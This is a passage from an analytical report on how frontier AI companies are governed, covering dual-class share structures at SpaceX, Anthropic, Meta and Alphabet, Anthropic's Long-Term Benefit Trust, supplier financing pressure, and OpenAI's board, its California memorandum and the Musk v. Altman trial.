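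In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that some congressional offices had requested the text, that the team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the document himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He acknowledged mistakes in the process. Intent is harder to judge when a chief executive disowns part of what his staff sent out, because it is unclear whose intentions count. The congressional offices still received the draft as Anthropic's proposal.

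By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the leaked bill is evidence of industry action but not of capture, because Congress has not adopted it and so it has not changed policy. The critics have a serious case on the first step, since a rule that made dangerous models harder to stop would probably fail to serve the public. The company's intent is still unclear. Hashim saw it putting business interests ahead of safety, but also trying to protect itself from an unpredictable administration that had targeted it. A company can have good reason to fear arbitrary government power and still propose limits on that power that leave the public less safe.

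If Congress passes a frontier AI law, researchers can compare it with the draft clause by clause. Matching language would show where the words came from, but not that Anthropic pushed them on unwilling legislators, since some offices had apparently asked for text. The case for capture would be much stronger if the clauses that critics attacked survived, the security provisions disappeared, and records showed that Anthropic had pressed for that result.

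The requests from Congress also show how much legislators depend on the industry for expertise. A congressional office may have nobody who knows how a frontier model could escape its developer's control, and the people who do know mostly work for companies with a stake in the answer. Excluding them would produce worse rules. Wei and colleagues instead recommend building technical capacity in government and civil society, through funding independent of industry and through public computing infrastructure for AI. Officials could then use what a company tells them about its models without relying on the company to draft the law.

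## Control concentrated in a few people

Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, so much of the restraint on an American AI company has to come from its own shareholders and directors. They cannot restrain it much if the chief executive picks the directors and outvotes the other shareholders. Concentrated control is one of the easier warning signs to observe, because a publicly traded company must disclose who holds the votes. It is harder to interpret, because a founder whom nobody can remove can ignore a safety warning but can also shelve a profitable model that other shareholders would want to sell.

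### Three questions about control

Control is concentrated when the same person, or a small group that normally acts together, is the answer to most of these questions:

1. Who wins a shareholder vote? Anyone with more than half the votes decides every matter that needs a simple majority, however many other people own shares.
2. Who can remove the chief executive? The board has the formal power, so it matters who can remove the directors. If the chief executive can, directors who plan to dismiss him may lose their own seats first.
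3. Who can change the rules? A company's charter and bylaws set out its voting rights, board seats and special protections. A safeguard is worth little if the people it restrains can repeal it.

The answers can differ within one company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together outvote all other shareholders, but neither is its chief executive. The two founders can therefore have the chief executive dismissed, even though Alphabet's public shareholders can't.

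### The control gap

The control gap is the difference between a holder's share of the votes and their share of economic ownership. A person with 30% of the shares and 30% of the votes has a gap of zero. Gaps appear when some shares carry more votes than others.

Suppose a founder owns all of a company's ten-vote shares, which make up a fraction *x* of its stock, and everyone else owns one-vote shares. The founder's share of the votes is 10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*), or 10*x* / (1 + 9*x*). The founder has a majority when *x* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. In a company with 11 shares, for example, a founder with one share has ten votes and the other ten shares have ten votes between them, so any larger fraction of the stock would give the founder a majority.

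| Founder's share of the stock | Founder's share of the votes | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 29 points |
| 9.1% | 50% | 41 points |
| 24% | 76% | 52 points |
| 50% | 91% | 41 points |

*All figures assume that the founder holds every ten-vote share and no others.*

The gap is the same for a founder with 9.1% of the stock as for one with 50%, although the second is far more secure. At 5% the gap is already wide, but the other shareholders can still outvote the founder. The gap is therefore a poor measure of control. It better measures how far the person in control is protected from the financial results of a decision. If a founder with 9.1% of the stock pushes through a project that loses $1 billion, the founder bears about $91 million of the loss. The other shareholders bear the rest, and they could not have voted the project down.

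### SpaceX's terms for its shareholders

SpaceX sells Class A shares with one vote each, while Elon Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each. When the company filed for its listing on 20 May 2026, Musk had 12.3% of Class A, 93.6% of Class B and 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). These figures imply that there were about 86 Class B shares for every 100 Class A shares. Musk would have held about 12 of the 100 and 80 of the 86, or roughly half of all the stock. His control gap, the difference between his share of the votes and his share of the stock, was then about 35 points.

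Of the other published estimates, one gives him 42.5% of the equity and 83.8% of the votes, a gap of about 41 points, and another gives him about 42% and 79%, a gap of 37 points. The estimates may differ partly because it is a matter of judgement whether to count shares he has not yet earned as part of his economic ownership. SpaceX's board granted him a billion restricted shares that he earns only if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people.

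Musk has a majority of the votes whichever estimate is right. Fortune (2026), citing an amended June filing, reported that he would have roughly 82.4% of the votes after the offering. SpaceX then sold 555,555,555 Class A shares at $135 each, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*. Investors therefore paid about $75 billion for shares that don't carry enough votes to outvote him.

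SpaceX said in an amended filing that Musk elects a majority of the directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and the remaining directors as long as he holds most of the votes overall. If SpaceX issued so many new Class A shares that he fell to 40% of all votes, he would lose the power to choose the minority of directors but could still choose the majority. He is also chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, and he could dismiss directors who tried to remove him from any of these posts.

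These votes make SpaceX a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from its requirements that most directors be independent of management and that independent directors oversee executive pay and director nominations. A controlled company can still follow those rules, so the status is a weaker warning sign than a decision to use the exemptions. SpaceX has said it intends to use some of them.

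Shareholders who lose votes can normally still go to court. SpaceX has narrowed that option with a bylaw on arbitration, in which a private arbitrator rather than a judge settles a dispute. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper, but it usually leaves no public ruling, and small shareholders may have to bring claims separately instead of combining them.

SpaceX has also reincorporated in Texas. Since 2025, Texas law has let a listed company set a minimum stake of up to 3% of its stock for shareholders who want to sue directors on its behalf. It also lets companies require a shareholder to hold $1 million in stock, or 3% of the votes, before putting a proposal on the ballot. In a company worth $1 trillion, 3% of the stock costs $30 billion, a threshold very few investors other than Musk could meet alone.

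Before SpaceX's shares went on sale, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, wrote to the company on 9 June to object to its share classes (CII, 2026). It warned that buyers of Class A stock would have little or no voice in governance even as their economic stake grew. It also cited the arbitration and Texas provisions.

SpaceX disclosed all this, which is a good answer to a hedge fund that could have chosen not to buy. It is a weaker answer to a pension fund that tracks a stock index, because the fund has to buy whatever joins the index. It is no answer to people who never bought shares but could still suffer from what xAI's models do.

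Lawsuits have restrained controlling founders before. In 2016, Facebook (now Meta) planned to issue non-voting shares so that Mark Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial. Zuckerberg had enough votes to approve the plan himself, so the lawsuit was the only real obstacle.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

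Anthropic's charter separates financial rights from voting rights more completely than SpaceX's does. It creates five classes of stock, three of which have no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
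| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

Because the Class F share has a fixed percentage of the votes, Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without reducing the founders' majority, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. A founder who instead holds ten-vote shares can eventually lose a majority if the company keeps issuing stock. Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders' votes will usually not change the result, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

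Lichtenberg reported that each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion together. Anthropic's charitable fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. If that means 5% of all shares, there are about 17 billion shares, and the founders own roughly 10% of them. The Class F share alone therefore gives the founders a control gap of about 40 points.

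The founders' real voting power is somewhat greater, because they can also vote their own Class A shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4% after the listing. With the charitable fund's 5%, about a third of the company belongs to holders without votes. The founders' 10% of all stock is therefore around 15% of the Class A stock that can vote, which adds about 7 points to their share of the vote. If all seven founders vote the same way, they have about 57% of the general vote, 47 points more than their share of the stock.

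Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they all do, they will own about 2% of the company, but the Class F share will still give them 50.1% of the vote. The gap that share creates between their votes and their ownership will widen to about 48 points. They will then bear even less of any loss they cause, which is usually read as a worse sign, but they will also have less to gain from a reckless release. The control gap is the same whether a founder sells shares and keeps the cash or gives the money away.

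The founders who remain in their jointly owned company decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four people can currently decide its vote. If no majority agrees, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal favoured by 60% of Class A votes would then receive 60% of the total and pass. Public shareholders can decide an issue only when the founders are split. The Class F share lapses if the number of founders in the company, originally seven, stays below three for 90 days. It has no fixed expiry date, so the arrangement could last for decades.

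### How far the trust limits the founders

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, so the founders, unlike Musk at SpaceX, cannot replace most of the board. Popular AI noted that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. To remove the chief executive, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them with people who would do it, which makes the independence of those directors crucial.

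The trust's four-to-three majority is also weaker than it looks. According to Zinner, the trust needs an additional approval for one of its four seats, so it fully controls only three. In October 2026, before the listing, one of the four seats was empty, which left three trust-elected directors and three others. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie on the board, loops noted, so Dario Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote. Observers should therefore count the trust-elected directors in office, because a vacancy can remove the trust's majority without any change in the rules.

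Much also depends on the trustees, who serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Stokel-Walker reported that the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, the law professor, told him that this might help preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the design a gamble on the trustees' character. At the time of the listing, one of the five places was vacant, and the four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That criticism matters most when the directors have to judge a technical dispute about whether a model is safe.

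The trust also has to survive attempts to change it. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, but neither group can do it alone. The founders have the Class F share for this purpose, and the employees have Class E shares, which let them vote on a few protected matters.

An override has a legitimate purpose. The trustees choose their own successors and answer to no shareholders, so without an override it would be very hard to correct a trust that became incompetent or started to serve an outside interest. Requiring the employees' consent is also better than leaving the choice to the founders. But employees depend on the founders for their jobs, and most of them probably own stock that could lose value if the trust held back a model. They are therefore most likely to side with the founders in exactly the kind of dispute the trust exists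 for. The size of the required majority matters a great deal, because half the staff might back a popular chief executive within a day, but 90% would be much harder to gather.

AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* described an earlier charter under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained power. But loops found no such override in the charter that applied in October 2026. That charter required the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock, and loops inferred that any way of dissolving the trust had to be in its unpublished agreement. Anyone relying on the trust as a safeguard should therefore check which charter their information is based on.

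### Meta and Alphabet

Meta and Alphabet use the simpler method of giving some shares ten votes each. In recent years Zuckerberg has had roughly 13% of Meta's stock and 60% of its votes, a control gap of about 47 points. Alphabet's two founders together have had slightly more than half the votes. Alphabet also has a class of non-voting shares, which it can issue to employees and investors without diluting the founders' votes.

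| Company | Who wins a general shareholder vote | Who can replace most directors | Who can change the main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk | Musk | Musk, with directors he elects |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, with directors he elects |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | Page and Brin, if they agree | Page and Brin, with directors they elect |
| Anthropic | The founders, if at least four agree | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Several groups; founders and employees can overrule the trust |

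*Position as of December 2026.*

Anthropic, like SpaceX, has described itself as a controlled company, so a search for that label would find both, even though they differ in who chooses their directors. Alphabet's founders have nearly the same voting power as Anthropic's, but Alphabet has no equivalent of the trust that chooses most of Anthropic's board.

### Control without votes

Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic but has no vote in general matters. It also sells Anthropic computing capacity and has promised it financing, which could give Google influence beyond its voting rights. This is a particular problem in AI because a company that loses access to chips or data centres can't train its next model.

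Anthropic's listing involved several such relationships. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold about $26.0 billion of Class N shares to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of these companies already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers loans that help it pay for that equipment, and now owns about $1 billion of its stock.

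Some of this financing comes with conditions. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, of which $30 billion depended on milestones, according to Nolan (2026). AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Zinner calculated that Google and AMD's share purchases in November turned $12.5 billion of this promised financing into cash and reduced what Anthropic could request later by the same amount. The total available from the two agreements stayed the same, but Anthropic no longer had to meet conditions to get that part of it.

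The commitments in the other direction are much larger. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, based on Anthropic's October filing. Zinner put Anthropic's contractual commitments of all kinds at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026.

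These obligations can influence a safety decision even if no supplier asks for anything. Suppose Anthropic's directors want to delay a model for six months. The company would lose expected revenue but still owe the same rent on its data centres. If it then missed payments, its landlords and lenders would gain rights under their contracts. Knowing this, the directors may approve the release because they think the company cannot afford the delay. An investigator would not detect this pressure by looking for threats in letters from suppliers such as Google.

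The pressure from suppliers is probably moderate now. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, which would cover the coming year's commitments with over $40 billion left even if it earned nothing. It also has several suppliers, who compete with one another and would lose a very large customer if it failed. Zinner rightly cautioned that a supplier's contractual rights don't show that it has ever used them to pressure Anthropic. The pressure would grow if the company spent its cash, came to depend on one supplier for most of its computing, or accepted financing that required it to reach a revenue target or release a model by a certain date. These developments would be better signs of pressure than the size of a supplier's shareholding.

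Formal control can matter little when people without votes refuse to cooperate, as happened at OpenAI. Its board was legally entitled to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and did so on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker recalled that employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had no seat on the board. But it had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, so the directors risked supervising a company without employees.

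### The case for founder control and the evidence on returns

Founders who keep control usually argue that it protects them from investors who want quick profits, since training a model or developing a new chip can take years to pay off and shareholders can sell at any time. An AI founder can add that those shareholders might vote against safety measures that cost money. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out that without special shares, Anthropic's founders would have had only a limited say once the company had public investors.

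Investors increasingly accept the bargain. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Lichtenberg also reported Ritter's finding that, since 1980, technology companies that listed with two classes of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

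The difference of about 21 points is large, but founder control may not have caused it. Investors let founders keep extra votes when they badly want to own the company, so companies with founder control may simply have been more promising from the start. Google, for example, would have had a very good search engine even if it had listed with one vote per share. A few enormous successes can also raise the group's average. Three years is a short period in which to judge an arrangement that may last for a founder's lifetime.

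The case against founder control is that it encourages private benefits, which are gains that only the controlling shareholder receives. They include excessive pay, favourable deals with the founder's other businesses, and expensive projects that mostly serve the founder's ambitions. A wider gap between the founder's voting power and his share of the stock makes them more tempting. If a founder with 10% of the stock moves $100 million from the company to himself, his shares lose $10 million and he comes out $90 million ahead. With half the stock, he would gain only $50 million.

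Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie tested this prediction on American companies in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009). As the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake widened, outside investors placed a lower value on each dollar of cash the company held, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it. Chief executives also received higher pay, and companies more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Because the study compared companies with wider and narrower gaps, it is better evidence about the gap than a comparison of companies with one and two share classes. But the gaps were not assigned at random, and founders who intended to spend freely may have insisted on more votes.

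Later research suggests that both sides may be right about different periods. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with two share classes tend to have higher valuations than similar single-class companies when they list, but that the advantage disappears after several years. A founder's vision may be worth most when a company is young, but the founder's power to resist correction remains as the company ages. For this reason, many institutional investors want extra votes to expire after a fixed period, often seven years. Anthropic's Class F share expires only when enough founders leave.

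These studies give outsiders reason to examine how SpaceX planned to use the money it expected to raise. Fortune reported that the company had already committed more than three-quarters of it to repaying debt held by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, Musk's X Corp. and investors in xAI, and to buying radio spectrum from EchoStar. Repaying debt is ordinary, and SpaceX took on the xAI debts along with a business it now owns. To tell whether Musk or his associates gained at other shareholders' expense, an outsider would need to know the terms of the debt and whether anyone independent of Musk had approved them.

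### Why good returns do not show accountability to the public

All of these studies examine whether founder control is good for shareholders. A company's share price doesn't show whether founder control protects the people its models might harm. A company that pays for only part of the damage it causes can profit from a release even if the damage to outsiders far exceeds what the company earns. In Ritter's figures, such a company would look like a success for founder control. Its shareholders would have no reason to complain, and a founder who faced no restraint from anyone else could approve another release like it.

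The research on private benefits can mislead in the opposite direction. If a founder shelves a profitable model because it might help someone make a biological weapon, the other shareholders lose money and the founder gets what he wanted. In the company's accounts, this could look much like a vanity project. A study could correctly count the decision as a cost of founder control to shareholders, even though people who worry about biological weapons would want more decisions like it.

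Outsiders can learn more from decisions in which profit and safety clearly conflicted. It would count in a founder's favour if he had repeatedly given up revenue for safety when no law, customer or competitor gave him a reason to. Even then, the public would be relying on his priorities staying the same. Musk could change SpaceX's policy on releasing models tomorrow, and shareholders who disagreed would not have the votes to reverse it.

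## Boards that cannot or do not overrule management

Unlike Musk at SpaceX, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does not control the votes that elect the company's directors. The directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation choose the company's directors, who can dismiss him. This appears to be a much stronger check than SpaceX has, though directors with full legal power over a chief executive may still let him do as he likes because they owe him their seats, have money in the same ventures, or remember what happened to the last directors who opposed him.

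### Independence on paper and in practice

A director is formally independent if they have no job at the company, no large stake in it and no other tie that would obviously bias a decision. Stock exchanges rely on such tests because outsiders can check most of them against public records. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The board itself decides whether a director has such a relationship or interest.

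Independence in practice is a willingness to refuse the chief executive something he badly wants. An old friend of the chief executive could pass the formal test and never refuse him anything, while a large investor could fail it and ask the hardest questions in the room. Nobody can observe willingness directly, but outsiders can look for four signs that it is missing:

- **Co-option:** a large share of the directors joined after the current chief executive took office.
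- **Board overlap:** many members of an overseeing board also sit on the board they oversee.
- **Outside interests:** directors and executives own stakes in businesses that trade with the company.
- **An unused veto:** the board has never refused management anything important.

### Directors who joined under the chief executive

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measures co-option as the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. Chief executives usually influence the choice of new directors, who may then feel some loyalty to them.

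The study covered large, medium and small American companies from 1996 to 2010. Average co-option, the share of directors who had joined the board under the current chief executive, was 47%. Where co-option was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results. An increase of one standard deviation, which represents a typical difference between companies, weakened the link between results and dismissal by about two-thirds. For example, a bad year that would normally raise the chance of dismissal by three percentage points would raise it by only one. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also received higher pay that was no more closely tied to results, and their companies spent more on buildings and equipment.

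The share of formally independent directors explained little about any of these outcomes. Coles and colleagues then separated the independent directors by whether they had joined before or after the chief executive took office. Boards with more independent directors who had joined before were stricter about both pay and poor performance, while boards with more who had joined after were more lenient, as if those directors weren't independent.

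High co-option could simply result from good management, because a successful chief executive stays longer and more directors join in the meantime. To address this, the study removed the part of co-option that the chief executive's time in office could predict, and the findings were similar. It also used a 2002 change in stock-exchange rules that required most directors to be independent. Companies that fell short had to appoint new independent directors, which raised their co-option for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's performance. The main findings mostly held for these companies too. This is fairly good evidence that co-option weakens oversight, and it suggests that a reform meant to strengthen boards may have weakened some of them.

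The evidence on dismissals is rougher. Companies often present a firing as a resignation, so the study counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out. This measure includes people who left for better jobs and omits anyone the board fired at 60 or older.

Co-option is also of little use for assessing a company whose founder has always run it. Mark Zuckerberg has been Meta's chief executive from the beginning, so every other director joined under him, and the measure would be close to 1 even if they opposed him at every meeting. Weighting directors by their years of service does not solve this problem, but it can change the result at other companies. Suppose two of a board's five directors have served for 12 years each and three joined two years ago under a new chief executive. Plain co-option is 3/5, or 0.6, while the weighted version is 6/30, or 0.2.

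*The bright side of co‐opted boards*, a later study, found that co-opted boards promote innovation, because managers who are less afraid of losing their jobs can take more risks on new ideas. Shareholders may welcome that, but people who worry about frontier models have less reason to, since a chief executive who does not fear dismissal may also take more risks with safety.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

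In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Only Toner had joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019, so co-option was 1/6, or about 0.17. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, as Stokel-Walker recounted.

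Some of the evidence behind that complaint became public in 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he had spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's shortcomings as a leader, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. When lawyers asked Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always" after a long pause.

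Altman returned four days after his dismissal because staff had threatened to leave with him. Many had a strong financial reason to make that threat. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering marking the company's equity down to zero. After Altman returned, employees sold shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, compared with $29 billion a year earlier. Employees may also have thought the board was wrong, especially since it had told them little about its reasons.

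The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. It found that the board had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The directors who oversaw it had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, which made it awkward for them to judge whether he should have been dismissed.

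The review is evidence against the popular story that a cautious board tried to stop a dangerous product. But trust still matters for safety, because directors learn about a model's risks mainly from management and can't properly judge a release if they can't believe the chief executive.

The crisis also raised the board's co-option. Only two of the six, D'Angelo and Altman, serve on the foundation's 11-member board today. The other nine directors joined after Altman became chief executive, so co-option is 9/11, or 0.82, nearly five times what it was when the board dismissed him. This fits the pattern in Coles and colleagues' data, although one company is not enough to confirm it. Altman also did not necessarily choose the directors who joined during his tenure. He was not on the board when the first replacements joined, and state officials later demanded changes to its membership.

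### The memorandum with California

Those demands arose from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state and could have challenged the plan. In the memorandum, dated 27 October, he agreed not to object on conditions that included these:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain, the campaign coalition, noted that this second power is not exclusive.
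- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not the company, and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes this authority.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. He can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
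- Within a year, at least one more foundation director must serve only on the foundation's board.

The committee therefore has real stop authority, unlike OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. The membership conditions matter because without them the two boards could have had the same members, and the foundation's directors would have been supervising themselves.

OpenAI met the last condition on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. This differed slightly from the memorandum's wording, which called for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) to serve only on the foundation's board. That could mean that someone already on both boards had to give up a company seat. The Delaware Department of Justice announced the state's parallel decision not to object in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI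 recapitalization* (2025). Delaware asked only that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, stay off the company's board, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's condition.

Nine of the 11 foundation directors still sit on both boards. They are not the same nine who joined after Altman became chief executive:

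| Foundation directors | Joined before Altman became chief executive? | Also on the company's board? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and D'Angelo | Yes | Yes |
| Bret Taylor (chair), David Vélez, Robin Vince and four others | No | Yes |
| Kolter and Christiano | No | No |

*Position as of December 2026.*

No director who joined before Altman became chief executive serves only on the foundation's board. To win a full board vote in a dispute with the company, Kolter and Christiano would need the support of four of the other nine directors. They have a better chance of stopping a release through the safety committee, which can do so without a full board vote.

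Some overlap is useful because directors who attend the company's board meetings know more about its finances, staff and plans. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* speculates that the 2023 board misjudged the reaction to Altman's dismissal because it was too removed from employees and from OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. The chapter also cites research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe. In that research, some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep profit from becoming the overriding goal, but the companies also do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. Two separate directors out of 11 is very little separation by that standard.

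Overlap should matter least in safety decisions, where the memorandum requires the company's directors to consider only the mission. It matters more for other questions, such as how fast to expand or how much the foundation should give up to attract investors. Even on safety, a legal duty may not change how people think. Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum's remedy is annual training on whom these directors owe duties to. The company's own chief compliance officer provides it together with outside lawyers.

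A year after the agreement, campaigners graded OpenAI's compliance in the *OpenAI Report Card*. They concluded that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The number of separate directors supports the first conclusion. The second depends on how much independence the attorney general meant to secure, and he could have asked for a majority of separate directors if he had wanted one.

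The report card is less reliable on the safety committee. The memorandum requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, research access and other services that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and it lets the foundation's board settle any disagreement. It does not require the foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, although the report card says it does. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain doubted that a handful of part-time directors could realistically do the committee's job. The foundation can request help for the committee, but this right does not resolve that doubt unless the foundation uses it.

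### Business interests and *Musk v. Altman*

A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and a business in which its own directors or executives have a personal interest. Evidence from Musk's lawsuit revealed several such interests at OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists three:

- Cerebras makes AI chips. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it about two months after the memorandum, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own part of it.
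- Helion Energy is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion, and OpenAI has been negotiating to buy power from the company.
- Sierra sells AI agents to businesses. Its chief executive is Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, and it is one of OpenAI's official partners.

Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total. D'Angelo has an interest in Cerebras, and he is the only director besides Altman who was on the board before Altman became chief executive. By the measure of co-option, that should make him the director most able to challenge Altman, but both men stand to gain from one of OpenAI's largest contracts.

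Altman testified that he generally recused himself from decisions in which he might have a conflict of interest. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts and had sent the board a note describing them before it updated its policy, The Standard reported. Good governance normally requires disclosure and recusal, but they work less well for a chief executive than for an ordinary director, because the employees who negotiate a deal in his absence still report to him and may know what he owns. To judge a particular deal, an investigator would need to know who negotiated it, whether directors with no stake approved it, and what competing suppliers had offered.

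The report card calls these deals a pattern of self-dealing, but Altman's stakes in the suppliers do not by themselves show that OpenAI overpaid. Someone who has invested heavily in chips and energy will probably own part of any supplier an AI company might want. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Investigators may be able to obtain the terms of the deals.

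These interests could affect safety decisions as well as prices. A long pause in training would reduce OpenAI's need for chips and electricity, which would hurt the companies that sell them. An executive with a large stake in such a company would have a personal reason to oppose a pause, even if he had stayed out of the original contract negotiations.

The trial did not settle any of this. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $44 million, claimed that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the restructuring and redirect as much as $150 billion to charity. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury unanimously rejected the claims after about two hours because Musk had missed the three-year time limit (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory,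 but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims as untimely.

Musk had left the board in 2018 and did not sue until February 2024. He argued that he discovered the full extent of OpenAI's change of direction only in 2022. OpenAI replied that the for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first investment had been public knowledge since 2019, and the jurors sided with OpenAI on timing. They never decided whether the leaders had betrayed the mission, so the verdict neither cleared OpenAI's board nor proved the accusations made at the trial.

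The testimony is still useful because witnesses gave it under oath, but Musk owned a rival AI company by the time he sued. He therefore had a reason to damage OpenAI as well as a reason to defend a charity. His lawyer cited eight witnesses who had said that Altman misled or lied to people, and Musk was one of them. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings.

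The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed too late* pointed out that the case also left open whether donors to a nonprofit AI company can challenge its conversion in court. The usual legal position is that state authorities enforce a charity's obligations. If that holds, the public depends on the attorneys general of California and Delaware to act when the foundation's directors do not.

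### Whether the board has ever said no

If directors have never used their veto, they may be afraid to use it, managers may drop proposals they expect to lose, or no proposal may have been bad enough yet. A short record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Suppose a vigilant committee would refuse 5% of the releases it reviewed. The chance that it would approve the first ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that it would approve the first 50 is only about 8%, so after 50 approvals without a refusal, an outsider would have good reason to doubt its vigilance.

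The OpenAI board's most dramatic decision against management was to dismiss Altman, and the dismissal lasted four days. The safety committee is not publicly known to have used its authority to halt any release, including that of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned for October 2026 but shelved in September after the model did poorly in safety tests.

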